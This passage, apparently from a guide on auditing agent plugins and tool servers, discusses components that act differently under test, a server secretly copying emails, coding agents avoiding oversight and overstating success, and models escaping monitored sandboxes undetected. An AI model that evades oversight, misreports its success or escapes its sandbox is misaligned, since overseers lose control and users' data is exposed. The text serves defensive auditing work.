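If a component's effect shrinks in an obvious test, the auditor has to find out whether the component or the host reacted to the test. If the component is a skill, the auditor can find out by running its script without the host. For other components, the auditor can repeat the comparison with a harmless component that has a known effect. If that effect shrinks too, the host is the more likely cause.

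### Building tests from real work

The best way to make a test look like real work is to reuse real tasks. A company can take tasks its staff have already given to an agent, restore the files to their state at the time, and run the tasks with and without the component. These tests also contain the ordinary phrases, dates and file names that might act as triggers, about as often as they appear in real use.

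Recorded tasks have their own signs that they are tests. The company has to replace customers' names and passwords, and the replacements may look fake. Websites will have changed since the original task, and simulated copies may respond differently from the real sites. Old records also can't include new kinds of work that people take up because they have the component.

Real records also show how often agents misbehave without any planted objective. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of avoiding oversight in about 2% of them and of overstating success in another 2% or so. An auditor who found either behaviour in 2% of sessions with a new component would have no particular reason to blame the component.

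### Comparing on live work

A live comparison removes most of the signs of a test because the work is real. Over the same period, the company randomly assigns incoming tasks to a host with the component or a host without it. When an update arrives, the company can give half its users the new version and keep the other half on the old one. If the component changes its behaviour with the update, the two groups will start to differ.

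Since real users depend on the results, the trial should begin with actions the company can reverse. The agent can write emails that wait in an outbox, propose code changes on a separate copy, or prepare payments that a person approves later. With postmark-mcp, a record of each email's recipients would have shown the secretly copied address the first time someone used the new version.

This has three important limits:

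- Some harm can't be reversed. Once a password or a patient's record has left the company, nobody can call it back, so the trial should use temporary keys and begin with data of little value.
- Holding actions back changes what the component sees. A tool that checks whether its emails have arrived could notice that they haven't.
- Small effects and rare triggers still take thousands of tasks to detect.

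A live trial also tests only how a server treats the company that runs the trial. That may be enough for the company's own decision, but a server that targets particular customers could treat another company differently.

### Limiting what the component can do

All of these methods depend on the component misbehaving while somebody is watching. Limiting its permissions works whether or not the component recognises a test, because it can't steal a password it can't reach. This is the main argument for strict limits where detection is unreliable, as with remote tools and components that update often.

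Many agents currently do the opposite. Red Hat (2026) warns that a Claude Code plugin inherits all of the user's permissions and that nothing runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that agents with more access can do more harm.

The agent software can start by limiting a component to the access listed in its capability contract. An email tool has to send emails, but the software can reject any recipient the user didn't approve. This would have stopped postmark-mcp's secret copies if the tool had no other way to reach the network. AIR's changed page would have had little effect on an agent that couldn't download and run new programs. Trent also recommends keeping long-lived passwords and cloud keys out of the agent's reach.

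The software that enforces the limits has to be separate from the agent and strong enough that the agent can't get around it. AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards turned off, refused to try in 64% of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that a stronger sandbox both blocks simple escapes and makes the remaining ones easier to detect.

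Permissions can't prevent a component from misusing access that its job requires. For example, an email service has to receive the emails it sends, and its operator can read them. Permissions also can't prevent slanted advice, which needs no special access. To guard against that, the user can ask a second tool from an unrelated maker and approve each purchase personally. This stops either tool from deciding alone, though it doesn't reveal which one is biased.
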